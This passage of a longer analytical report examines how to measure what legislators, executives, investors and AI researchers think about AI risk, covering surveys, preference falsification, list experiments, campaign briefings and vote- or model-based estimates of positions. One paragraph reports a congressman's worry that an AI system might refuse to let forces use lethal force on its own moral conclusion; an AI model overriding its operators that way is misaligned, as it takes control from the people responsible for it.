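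The investors' answer is more informative, because executives sometimes blame shareholders for low safety spending, and these investors wanted companies to spend more. But investors risk no money by saying so in a survey. A better test would be whether they keep their shares when a company's safety spending reduces its profits.

Most corporate leaders also buy AI rather than develop it. A bank that installs a customer-service chatbot may count data security and staff training in its safety budget. Its chief executive can raise that budget without affecting the pace of AI research. The result is therefore weak evidence about the few executives who decide how fast the most capable models advance.

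### AI researchers

Pollsters can reach far more AI researchers than politicians or chief executives. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that a team at University College London emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, and about 5.3% of those invited finished it.

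An open question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The result that attracts most attention is that 3.4% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity could not reverse. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate.

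The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not follow human values or instructions (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together the four categories come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, and probably a little less because one answer could fall into several categories. Concern about powerful AI escaping control was still a minority worry, but about three times as common as the existential risk category alone.

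People's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think other dangers are. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction at one in twenty and still name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already doing harm. An earlier survey, from 2023, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The objection is reasonable, but their own question allows only one worry per person, so it leaves out every danger that someone ranks second.

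Neither question measures what researchers want done. The London survey came closer with the statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, about half of the sample, were much more likely to agree with it than those who did not. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). The same belief seems to make some researchers want faster development and others fear the outcome. Knowing that an executive expects superhuman AI is therefore not enough to infer whether he wants to slow it down.

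O'Donovan and colleagues report on a smaller survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This suggests caution, but only weakly, because few people would choose an unacceptable balance.

Researchers differ from the public most clearly in how optimistic they are about AI. In the London survey, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The experts Pew surveyed were less worried than the public about job losses (25% of experts were highly concerned, compared with 56% of the public),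 slightly more worried about inaccurate information (70% compared with 66%), and equally worried about biased decisions.

The two American groups hardly differed on regulation. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. More than half of each group had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

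Where experts worked made a larger difference. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. The overall figure for experts, 55%, is close to the academics' because they made up most of the sample. If half of these experts had come from universities and half from companies, it would have been about 50%. The London sample also consisted mostly of people in universities or research organisations (77%), while companies now do much of the most advanced work. Surveys of "AI experts" therefore probably make the people who build the leading systems look more critical of industry than they are.

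### Measuring a gap fairly

Comparing an elite figure from one survey with a public figure from another can mislead. Pew found that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a gap of 39 points. In Just Capital's survey, which asked a different question, 58% of the public thought AI would be a net positive for society. Comparing that figure with Pew's 56% for experts would suggest that the two groups agree.

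A gap between researchers and the public can also appear because more of the public answer "don't know". O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission before training their models on someone's text or images. Among researchers, 47% of academics and 43% of those in industry said yes, compared with 37% of the British public in an earlier poll. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with only 5% of the researchers. Among people who expressed an opinion, about 49% of the public wanted explicit permission, roughly the same as the academics and slightly more than the researchers in industry.

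Even when elites and the public answer the same question at the same time, part of the gap in their answers may come from demographics. Legislators and executives are more often male, older, richer and better educated than the public, and people with those characteristics may hold different views whether or not they have power. To separate the effects of demographics and power, an analyst can estimate what the public would think if it had the same demographic make-up as the elite.

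Take an invented example. Suppose 60% of the public favours a pause in AI development, with 70% of women and 50% of men in favour. In an elite that is 80% male, 40% are in favour, so the raw gap is 20 points. If the public were also 80% male, its support would be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%.

The elite's sex ratio therefore accounts for 60 − 54 = 6 points. The other 54 − 40 = 14 points separate members of the elite from ordinary people of the same sex. In general, if P is public support, E is elite support and C is what the elite's composition predicts, then

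P − E = (P − C) + (C − E).

The first bracket is the effect of composition and the second is what remains. The remaining 14 points might come from what elites know, from their interests, or from the pressures of the job. Some could come from characteristics the analyst left out, such as income. Adding income may enlarge the first bracket, but the analyst has to calculate the effect of all the characteristics together. Separate effects for sex and income can't be added up, because men earn more on average. The remainder will also include any difference between what elites privately think and what they are willing to tell a pollster, which calls for indirect questions.

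Electing more women would narrow the gap if most of it came from who gets elected, but if most of it came from doing the job, new members would come to think like the old ones, whoever they were.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer applied this idea to foreign policy in "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior". As Guntermann and Lenz describe it, he compared the answers of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public to 1,504 matched questions between 1975 and 2018. Depending on the year, the correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 (1 is a perfect match in pattern), and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Those differences accounted for much of the apparent disagreement between elites and the public.

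Guntermann and Lenz tested this with different data, which also covered subjects outside foreign policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 even without the adjustment. This is good support for Kertzer's finding, but a correlation does not show whether one group is consistently less favourable than the other. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of the public support three proposals, compared with 60%, 40% and 20% of the elite. The correlation is perfect, but elite support is 20 points lower on each proposal, and the second has majority support only among the public. Elites could therefore rank AI policies in the same order as voters and still reject most of them.

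Kertzer also looked at experiments in which researchers gave elites and the public the same information or scenario. The two groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, once he had allowed for the number of tests. Guntermann and Lenz are more doubtful about this result, because many of the experiments had no clear effect on anyone, and two groups that both fail to react will look alike. In the 30 cases where elites clearly reacted, their reaction differed from the public's in 19. That share is probably too high, because selecting cases where elites reacted strongly also tends to select cases where the groups differ. It remains uncertain whether elites respond to new information as the public does. A forecast that an AI accident would frighten legislators as much as voters relies on this less secure part of the research.

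### Which AI surveys allow the comparison

Pew's survey comes closest to what the method needs. Both groups answered the same questions within a few months of each other, and McClain and colleagues give separate figures for men and women. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among experts, it was 63% of men and 36% of women. These figures imply that about 74% of the experts were men. A public with that sex ratio would be

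0.74 × 22% + 0.26 × 12% = 19.4%

optimistic, instead of 17%. Sex therefore explains about 2 of the 39 points.

The calculation can also be done in reverse. If half of the experts were women, 49.5% of them would be optimistic instead of 56%, so sex would explain between 6 and 7 points of the gap. The two results differ because the difference between men and women is larger among experts than among the public. Either way, more than 30 points remain. Age, education and income might account for some of them, but people who have high hopes for AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and experts may know things that the public does not.

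The other surveys lack at least one thing that the comparison needs.

| Survey | Who answered | Same question to the public? | Figures by sex or party |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US AI experts, 2024 | Yes, at about the same time | Sex, for both groups |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers in 92 countries, 2024 | Some, in British surveys from 2023 | Sex, for researchers |
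| Just Capital, in Quartz | Company leaders and investors | On AI's net effect, but not on safety spending | None |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local US officials, 2022 and 2023 | No | Both, for officials |
| Appraise | British MPs, 2023 | No | Party, for MPs |
| Penta Group | US federal policymakers and staff, 2026 | No | Party, on AI use |
| Capitol Pulse, in HillFaith | Congressional aides | No | Both, for aides |

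The fairest comparison therefore comes from a survey of experts, few of whom can decide how AI is developed or regulated. The surveys that reach legislators and their staff have no matching sample of the public. A pollster could fill this gap fairly cheaply by taking questions that officials have already answered and putting them to officials and a public sample at the same time. Recruiting serving officials is difficult but possible. Anton Peez, for example, persuaded 253 US executive branch staff to take part in a paired study of attitudes to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

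An analyst can estimate the composition part for a legislature without surveying its members, because their sex, age and party are public. In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were more worried about too little regulation of AI than about too much. If members of an evenly divided Congress held the same views as their party's supporters, about 60% would share that worry, nearly the same percentage as among the public. So if Congress were much less worried than voters, its party balance would not explain the difference.

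## Views that decision-makers keep private

Some legislators have good reasons to hide, even from a pollster, that they worry about AI or that they hardly think about it. Social scientists have a theory of when people hide their views and several indirect ways of asking about them. On AI, though, most of the evidence comes from campaigners who have met politicians in private.

### Why politicians hide their views

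The main theory of preference falsification comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide this while the opposition looks weak, and their silence keeps the opposition looking weak.

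In Kuran's model, people consider both reputation and integrity when they decide what to say. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and a larger side has more to offer. Integrity matters because people dislike saying what they don't believe, and dislike it more the further it is from their real view. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. A secret ballot would remove the pressure from a legislator's donors and party (A in the decision model above), but her vote would still reflect her fear that China will race ahead (R).

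Some invented numbers show how the model works. Let x be how strongly a legislator privately favours binding restraint on AI, from 0 to 1, and let q be the share of her colleagues she expects to support it publicly. Speaking for restraint earns her 10q in reputation and 10x in integrity. Speaking against it earns her 10(1 − q) and 10(1 − x). She does better by speaking for restraint when

q + x > 1.

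Suppose x measures how strongly a legislator privately favours restraint, from 0 to 1. A legislator whose x is 0.8 will speak against restraint until she expects 20% of her colleagues to support it. One whose x is 0.3 privately leans against restraint but will support it in public once he expects more than 70% of his colleagues to do so. Legislators under this pressure therefore hide worry when caution is unpopular among their colleagues and hide indifference when it is popular.

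Two of Kuran's assumptions suit ordinary citizens better than legislators. He assumes everyone ends up taking a side, whereas a legislator can often say nothing. He also assumes one person's statement has almost no effect on the outcome, so people ignore the outcome when they choose what to say. But a committee chair may be able to get a bill passed by supporting it. She might speak out even if doing so could hurt her, or keep quiet and trade her support for something else she wants.

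Politicians may hide worry about AI because they fear ridicule. In 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), showed a draft statement to some British MPs and their staff. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they all replied that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Politicians may also fear well-funded opposition in elections. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million before the 2026 American midterm elections, through two campaign groups that aimed to unseat politicians they considered unhelpful to AI development.

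Party pressure varies between countries. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was in danger of outrunning human control. A member of his party who says the same now risks little ridicule. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so a Republican who wants binding restraint has to contradict him to say so.

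Legislators who don't care about AI have their own reasons to hide it. When eight in ten voters prefer a careful approach, a member who considers the danger a fad gains nothing by saying so and risks nothing by giving a speech in favour of responsible AI. García Martínez warns in her earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), that parliamentarians are also polite to visitors and won't tell them a meeting was a waste of time. She recommends judging their interest by what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event.

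### Why silence can end suddenly

Each legislator in the example above has a point at which she changes sides. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose ten legislators are deciding whether to speak out about AI, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks unprompted. The second joins because one person has spoken, the third joins because two have, and so on until all ten have spoken.

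If the second legislator's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still speaks, but nobody is willing to go second, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider would probably describe the first group as deeply worried about AI and the second as unworried except for one eccentric, although the groups are almost identical.

Granovetter used the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot, and concluded that it is hazardous to infer individuals' dispositions from what a group does. In his general rule, if a share r of people have spoken, the share who will have spoken at the next step is F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. To forecast a parliament's behaviour this way, an analyst would need to know nearly every member's threshold.

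The ten-person example probably exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when people sometimes act at random, a group's behaviour becomes less sensitive to small differences in its members' thresholds. Suppose one of the nine silent legislators accidentally reveals her opinion in an interview. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for everyone with a threshold of 2, and soon all ten have spoken. Politicians make such slips fairly often, so a missing second speaker may delay a cascade more often than it prevents one.

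Even with the model, a forecaster can't tell from silence alone whether members of a parliament are privately worried about AI or indifferent to it. That requires some way of learning what individual members think.

### Asking without exposing the answer

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. People in the first group read four harmless statements, such as "Rural bus services need more money", and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group read the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "I would vote to stop companies from building superintelligence."

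Because the split is random, both groups should agree with the four harmless statements about equally often. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of the second group agree with the sensitive one. If only 15% say so when asked directly, about half of those who agree are hiding it. The estimate is valid only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. Anyone who agrees with all five also reveals their view on the sensitive one, so researchers choose the other four so that few people will agree with all of them.

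This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 100 legislators in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28

either way, or 28 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be compatible with anything from 2% to 58%. Asking the same 200 legislators directly would give a margin of six or seven points. Even if all 650 British MPs took part in a list experiment, the margin would be about 15 points. A survey of the public can put 3,000 people in each group and reduce it to five, which is why list experiments suit publics better than parliaments.

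In an endorsement experiment, half of the respondents rate a proposal, such as compulsory safety tests, and the other half rate the same proposal after learning that a particular group supports it. If that group campaigns for a pause, the difference in ratings suggests what respondents think of people who want a pause. But the endorsement may also make respondents suspect that the proposal is stricter than it looks. This method needs large samples too.

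Confidential interviews are more practical with a small elite. An interviewer can ask a legislator which limits she would support if China accepted them too. Her answer helps separate her private preference from her fear of rivals. She may still tailor what she says to the interviewer, and outsiders can't check her answers.

Campaigners' accounts of private conversations have the same weaknesses and fewer safeguards. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) reports that some members of Congress privately praised his forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none would endorse it publicly. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* describes dinners at which other guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and a serving elected official replied that he was far more worried about AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent within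 three years and wipes out humanity.

Some people tell Soares that such officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear. The official at dinner went further than the other guests had, which he didn't need to do to flatter Soares, but he may have known what Soares thought. It is also easy to praise a book to its author's face. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, so those who privately admire it could be a small minority.

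People who no longer hold office were more forthcoming. Soares and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise. Their published endorsements include several from former officials, such as Fiona Hill, who had worked on the White House National Security Council. Preference falsification predicts this, because leaving office removes much of the pressure to conform. But former officials may also hold different beliefs from serving ones, and seven people is a very small sample.

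Even people who sincerely worry about AI don't always want to restrain it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April at which every member present voiced some anxiety. One feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion. That worry might lead him to demand more obedient AI without affecting whether he wants development to slow down.

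### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The largest body of field evidence comes from ControlAI, whose staff meet legislators, explain the danger as they see it and ask for a signature. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports that the organisation briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 and gained the support of more than 110 in Britain. The figure of 200 seems to include about 50 people in Canada and Germany, since ControlAI reports briefing over 150 on its page about its British work. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 British supporters, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

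The statement they signed says that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national security. It asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. Signing it therefore shows public support for regulation, a weaker measure than a pause or a ban. Some members want more. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 over 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which the government rejected.

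On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put ControlAI's success rate at about 48.5%, counting only politicians who had a meeting and weren't already supporters when it began. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. If all of the roughly 160 meetings were with politicians who weren't yet supporters, about 78 of them signed, and the other 47 or so supporters signed by email or before their meeting.

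The rate, like a survey of legislators, leaves out members who ignored the invitation, who are probably less interested in AI. García Martínez also began with parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. She later approached members more widely and followed up persistently, which should have reduced this bias, but a rate of one half among members who accepted a meeting can't be assumed to hold for Parliament as a whole.

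ControlAI's campaign provides almost no evidence about ministers' private views, because it aimed mainly at ordinary MPs and peers. lgonza and the co-author count about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister, but at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025. British ministers are also expected to defend government policy in public, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, is one of ControlAI's supporters. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been able to sign only because he had left office.

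How much should one signature change an observer's estimate of what a member privately wants? Suppose that before the meeting there is a 30% chance that she favours binding restraint. Suppose also that members who favour it sign 60% of the time, and that members who don't sign 20% of the time, out of politeness or because a colleague asked them to. The chance that any member signs is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32,

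and the chance that one who has signed really favours restraint is

0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

The signature raises the estimate from 30% to 56%, which still leaves plenty of doubt. If she refuses to sign, the estimate falls to about 18%.

These numbers are assumptions, and the real success rate can't confirm them. They imply that 32% of members would sign, close to the one in three that García Martínez reported in May 2025 but well below the later 48.5%. The model would produce 48.5% if 71% of those who accepted a meeting already favoured restraint, in which case 88% of signatories would favour it. It would also produce roughly that figure if only 30% favoured restraint, as originally assumed, but 44% of those who didn't signed anyway. In that case, only 37% of signatories would favour restraint.

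The calculation also assumes that the member had an opinion before anyone asked. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had briefed by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. Miotti writes that many had never heard of the dangers of superintelligence before being briefed. This suggests that the briefings often create opinions, whereas Kuran's model assumes that people already have private preferences and covers only whether they reveal them.

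The difference matters for forecasting because a member who has worried about AI for years will probably still worry next year, but if one meeting created her opinion, another could undo it. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology companies often lobby them about the benefits of AI. In March 2026, however, 11 MPs, including some signatories, co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This suggests that at least a few of the opinions last, however they were formed.

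ControlAI could test whether its briefings create opinions or uncover them by asking a list of members for their views in confidence, briefing a random half, and then asking everyone again. If briefings create opinions, the briefed half will change their answers and the others won't. If briefings uncover opinions, those who later sign will have favoured restraint from the start. Until someone does this, it seems more likely that briefings created the opinions of most members who signed after a meeting, because they knew so little beforehand. Those who signed without a meeting may have had a view already, or they may have followed colleagues.

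García Martínez's description of how support grew resembles Granovetter's model. The first few supporters were the hardest to find, because signing seemed riskier when nobody else had done it. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce colleagues and the work became easier. But by then constituents were also sending more emails, AI was causing more visible harm, and the team was more practised.

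ControlAI gained supporters more slowly after January 2026, so the totals don't show a cascade that kept accelerating. It had about 25 supporters in mid-May 2025, assuming one in three of those briefed had signed, and more than 110 by the end of January 2026, a gain of about ten a month. It gained at most 15 more in the three months to 5 May, or about five a month. It may have run out of receptive members or put more effort into other countries and requests.

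### What employees reveal about AI companies

Employees of AI companies have been more open than most legislators. In July 2026 some of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI companies also endorsed. An employer's endorsement makes a letter safer to sign, so signatures added after the endorsement are weaker evidence of what employees privately believe. Employees who don't sign may disagree with the letter, dislike petitions or fear for their careers.

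A resignation is stronger evidence because it requires a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

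Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. A researcher who stays may believe they can make the technology safer from inside, or that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. Resignations can make a company less cautious. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, and the next internal survey will show less concern even though nobody has changed their mind.

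Staff views may differ from those of their leaders. Executives face pressure from investors and rivals that researchers don't, and people who run AI companies usually want to build AI. But leaders' stated beliefs about the danger are fairly similar to those of their staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. If he and Hubinger both mean what they say, any disagreement between them is more likely to be about what to do than about how large the risk is.

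Some people doubt that the companies mean their warnings. Axios notes that critics called Hubinger's post fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. This would be preference falsification in the opposite direction, with people exaggerating their worry because it makes the product seem powerful. Parliamentarians raised the same suspicion with García Martínez. She answered that scientists with no product to sell give the same warnings, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Her answer defends those employees well, but it doesn't show that chief executives are sincere.

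Coxon's post may have affected legislators more than it affected his former employer. Miotti claims in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the post woke up lawmakers all over the world. Miotti was campaigning for a ban at the time, so his claim is weak evidence, but Kuran's model suggests how the post could have had this effect. A warning that so many people have seen raises a legislator's estimate of how many colleagues are worried, even if it teaches her nothing new about AI.

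People with such worries can also gain positions of power. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the same week the post spread. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. His board votes would reveal more about OpenAI's leadership than an employee letter could, but companies rarely publish directors' votes.

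## Inferring positions from votes, speeches and language models

Many legislatures publish how each member voted and what each said in debate, while most company boards do not. Analysts can use these records to estimate the positions of legislators who would never answer a survey, and some now use language models to do so. These methods rely on public conduct, so they are better at predicting votes than at revealing private preferences.

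### Turning votes into positions

An ideal point is a legislator's estimated position on a scale, usually running from left to right. The estimate depends on who votes with whom, so members who usually vote alike end up close together. A standard formula gives the chance that legislator i votes yes on bill j:

P(yes) = Φ(β_j x_i − α_j)

The legislator's position is x_i. The number β_j measures how sharply the bill divides one end of the scale from the other, and α_j measures how hard it is for a member in the middle to support the bill. The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

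Suppose that a higher x means more support for restraining AI, and that two imaginary legislators, Cole and Dunn, have positions of 1 and −0.5. A bill requiring safety tests has β = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Cole's chance of voting yes is Φ(1.5 − 0.5) = Φ(1), or 84%. Dunn's is Φ(−0.75 − 0.5) = Φ(−1.25), or 11%.

The analyst sees only the votes and has to infer the positions from them. Suppose Cole votes yes and Dunn votes no. With the positions above, the chance of that result is 0.84 × 0.89, or about 75%. If the two swapped positions, it would be 0.11 × 0.16, or about 2%. The vote is strong evidence that Cole favours restraint more than Dunn does. A computer applies the same reasoning to every member and every bill at once to find the numbers that make the whole voting record most probable.

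If two legislators both vote yes, swapping their estimated positions leaves the probability of those votes unchanged, so the vote can't show which of them is keener on restraint. A unanimous vote therefore can't be used to rank anyone, and a nearly unanimous one only separates a few dissenters from everyone else. For example, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed block on state AI laws, and that result can't be used to rank the 99.

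An ideal point also reflects whatever pressures affected the votes. Ames and Boyd, the legislators who voted against the same AI bill for opposite reasons, would look identical. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) describes every such estimate as an inseparable mixture of the true position and something peculiar to the data. The paper combines estimates from several sources and keeps what they share, which should remove the quirks of any one source. But a party leader can influence both a member's votes and speeches, and that influence would remain in the shared part.

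### Why AI is a hard case

Analysts usually have plenty of votes to work with. To place language models on the same scale as politicians, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected the votes of 1,327 members of Congress on 1,221 bills since 2007. But very few recorded votes are about AI. If every member voted on four AI bills consistently along one scale, the results would sort the legislature into at most five groups: members who supported all four bills, those who supported only the three easiest to support, and so on down to none.

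An analyst could fill the gap with each member's general left-right position, but this works only if opinions on AI divide the same way. The surveys of congressional aides and voters suggest that they often don't. Lee (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, warns that standard models are most likely to hide such divisions. Lee's alternative places legislators and bills on the same two-dimensional map, where members tend to support the bills nearest to them. This map can represent factions within a party, but a second dimension takes more votes to estimate.

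Protest votes cause a different error. In the formula, the chance of a yes vote can only rise or only fall from one end of the scale to the other. But a weak AI bill might lose votes at both ends, from members who want no regulation and from members who want a ban. The formula would then place the strongest supporters of restraint too close to its opponents.

*$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) reports that conventional estimates for 2019 to 2021 put Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of the House, near the middle of the Democrats because she sometimes voted against her party from the left. A method that allowed for protest votes moved her from 0.475 to 0.032 on a ranking from 0 (most progressive) to 1.

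### What legislators say about AI and work

Speeches can reveal positions on subjects that never reach a vote. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is the largest study of speeches on AI and draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. It focuses on AI's effects on work, so its results don't cover worries about catastrophe or loss of control.

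A search for a broad list of terms in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then processed each one and kept the 5,317 that connected AI or automation to work. It labelled these by whether the speaker described a threat, an opportunity or both, and by what response the speaker wanted. The model received each speech in its original language but not the speaker's party, which reduced the risk that it would label speakers as worried just because they were left-wing.

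The lead human coder labelled 538 speeches. The model's labels matched 97.8% of the coder's decisions about whether a speech concerned AI and work. For threat and opportunity labels, the model scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, and agreement about relevance fell to 85.8%. The labels are therefore reliable enough to compare parties, but a legislator may have given only one or two speeches on AI, so one wrong label could reverse her result.

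Party families differed widely. Among speeches with a clear view of AI's effects, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat to workers, and fewer than a third described an opportunity. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mentioned opportunity in roughly 80% to 86% of such speeches and threat in about a third. Greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity, while social democrats mentioned both about equally often. The radical right's emphasis on opportunity is surprising because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

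Across all parties, 55% of the responses speakers proposed were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 22% were about regulating or restricting it. The speakers look much less cautious than the public, but Chueri and Törnberg say they can't establish a gap because surveys of citizens cover different countries and periods.

The categories also do not match the three levels of caution well. "Regulation and restriction" includes moratoria and bans, but its largest topic was protection for copyright, creative work and the media (36%), and almost a quarter of it was regulation designed to be compatible with innovation. About 15% of the threats concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to speed up, so counting threats would overstate how many legislators want AI slowed.

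Chueri and Törnberg found that, controlling for party family, country and year, governing parties talked more about opportunity and investment, while opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. This doesn't show that taking office changes what politicians say, but if it does, an opposition politician's warnings about AI are a poor guide to what she would do as a minister.

Most legislators never speak about AI and work. Even in early 2026, only about 0.6% of speeches touched on the subject. Those who do speak may have volunteered because they care about it, or their party may have chosen them to present its line. Speeches also commit members to little, since a member can warn about AI and then vote against regulating it. Analysts learn most from speeches that break with the speaker's party, because these are hard to explain as obedience to the party.

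### Asking a language model to place politicians

Language models are trained on large amounts of news and commentary about politicians, so researchers have tried asking them where politicians stand. In an early example, *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names of two US senators and asked which was more liberal or more conservative. They did this three times for each of the 5,151 possible pairs of 102 senators.

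They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which also produces ratings for players from the results of matches. If senators i and j have scores λ_i and λ_j, then

ln(odds that the model picks i over j) = λ_i − λ_j.

A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the model picks i.

The scores had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used set of ideal points. Most of that correlation comes from separating Democrats from Republicans, which is easy. Among Republicans alone, the correlation was 0.649. In some cases where the two measures disagreed, the language model's placement was more plausible. For example, it ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator, while DW-NOMINATE put him nearer the centre because he sometimes voted against the Democrats.

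Wu and colleagues also asked about gun control, on which most sessions of Congress hold no votes. They checked the scores against a gun-safety law that the Senate passed in 2022, after the model's training data ended. The scores helped predict which Republicans would support the law, even after the researchers accounted for each member's general voting record.

A researcher could build a scale for AI in the same way, by asking a model which of two senators is more likely to support a pause. But many senators have said little about AI, whereas they have argued about guns for decades, so the model might guess from party or general reputation. Even the liberal-conservative scores were more closely related to how political activists saw the senators than to how the senators voted, once the researchers separated the two. Such scores measure reputation, which may differ greatly from a senator's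 private preferences.

Language models can also stand in for panels of experts. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, had three models compare 123 US federal agencies by how liberal people perceive them to be. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives. The agreement is strong, but the models may have seen the published survey results in training.

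Wu would use a model this way only if there is good reason to think the measured quality matters and if researchers can no longer run a survey that was once possible. Mass layoffs at the agencies in 2025 met the second condition, because experts' opinions afterwards would have reflected who had lost their jobs. Wu warns that the model probably hasn't learned enough about a group that nobody could have surveyed before the event. This rules out many of the elites who matter most for AI, such as the inner circle of a company's chief executive.

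### Can a model beat the party line?

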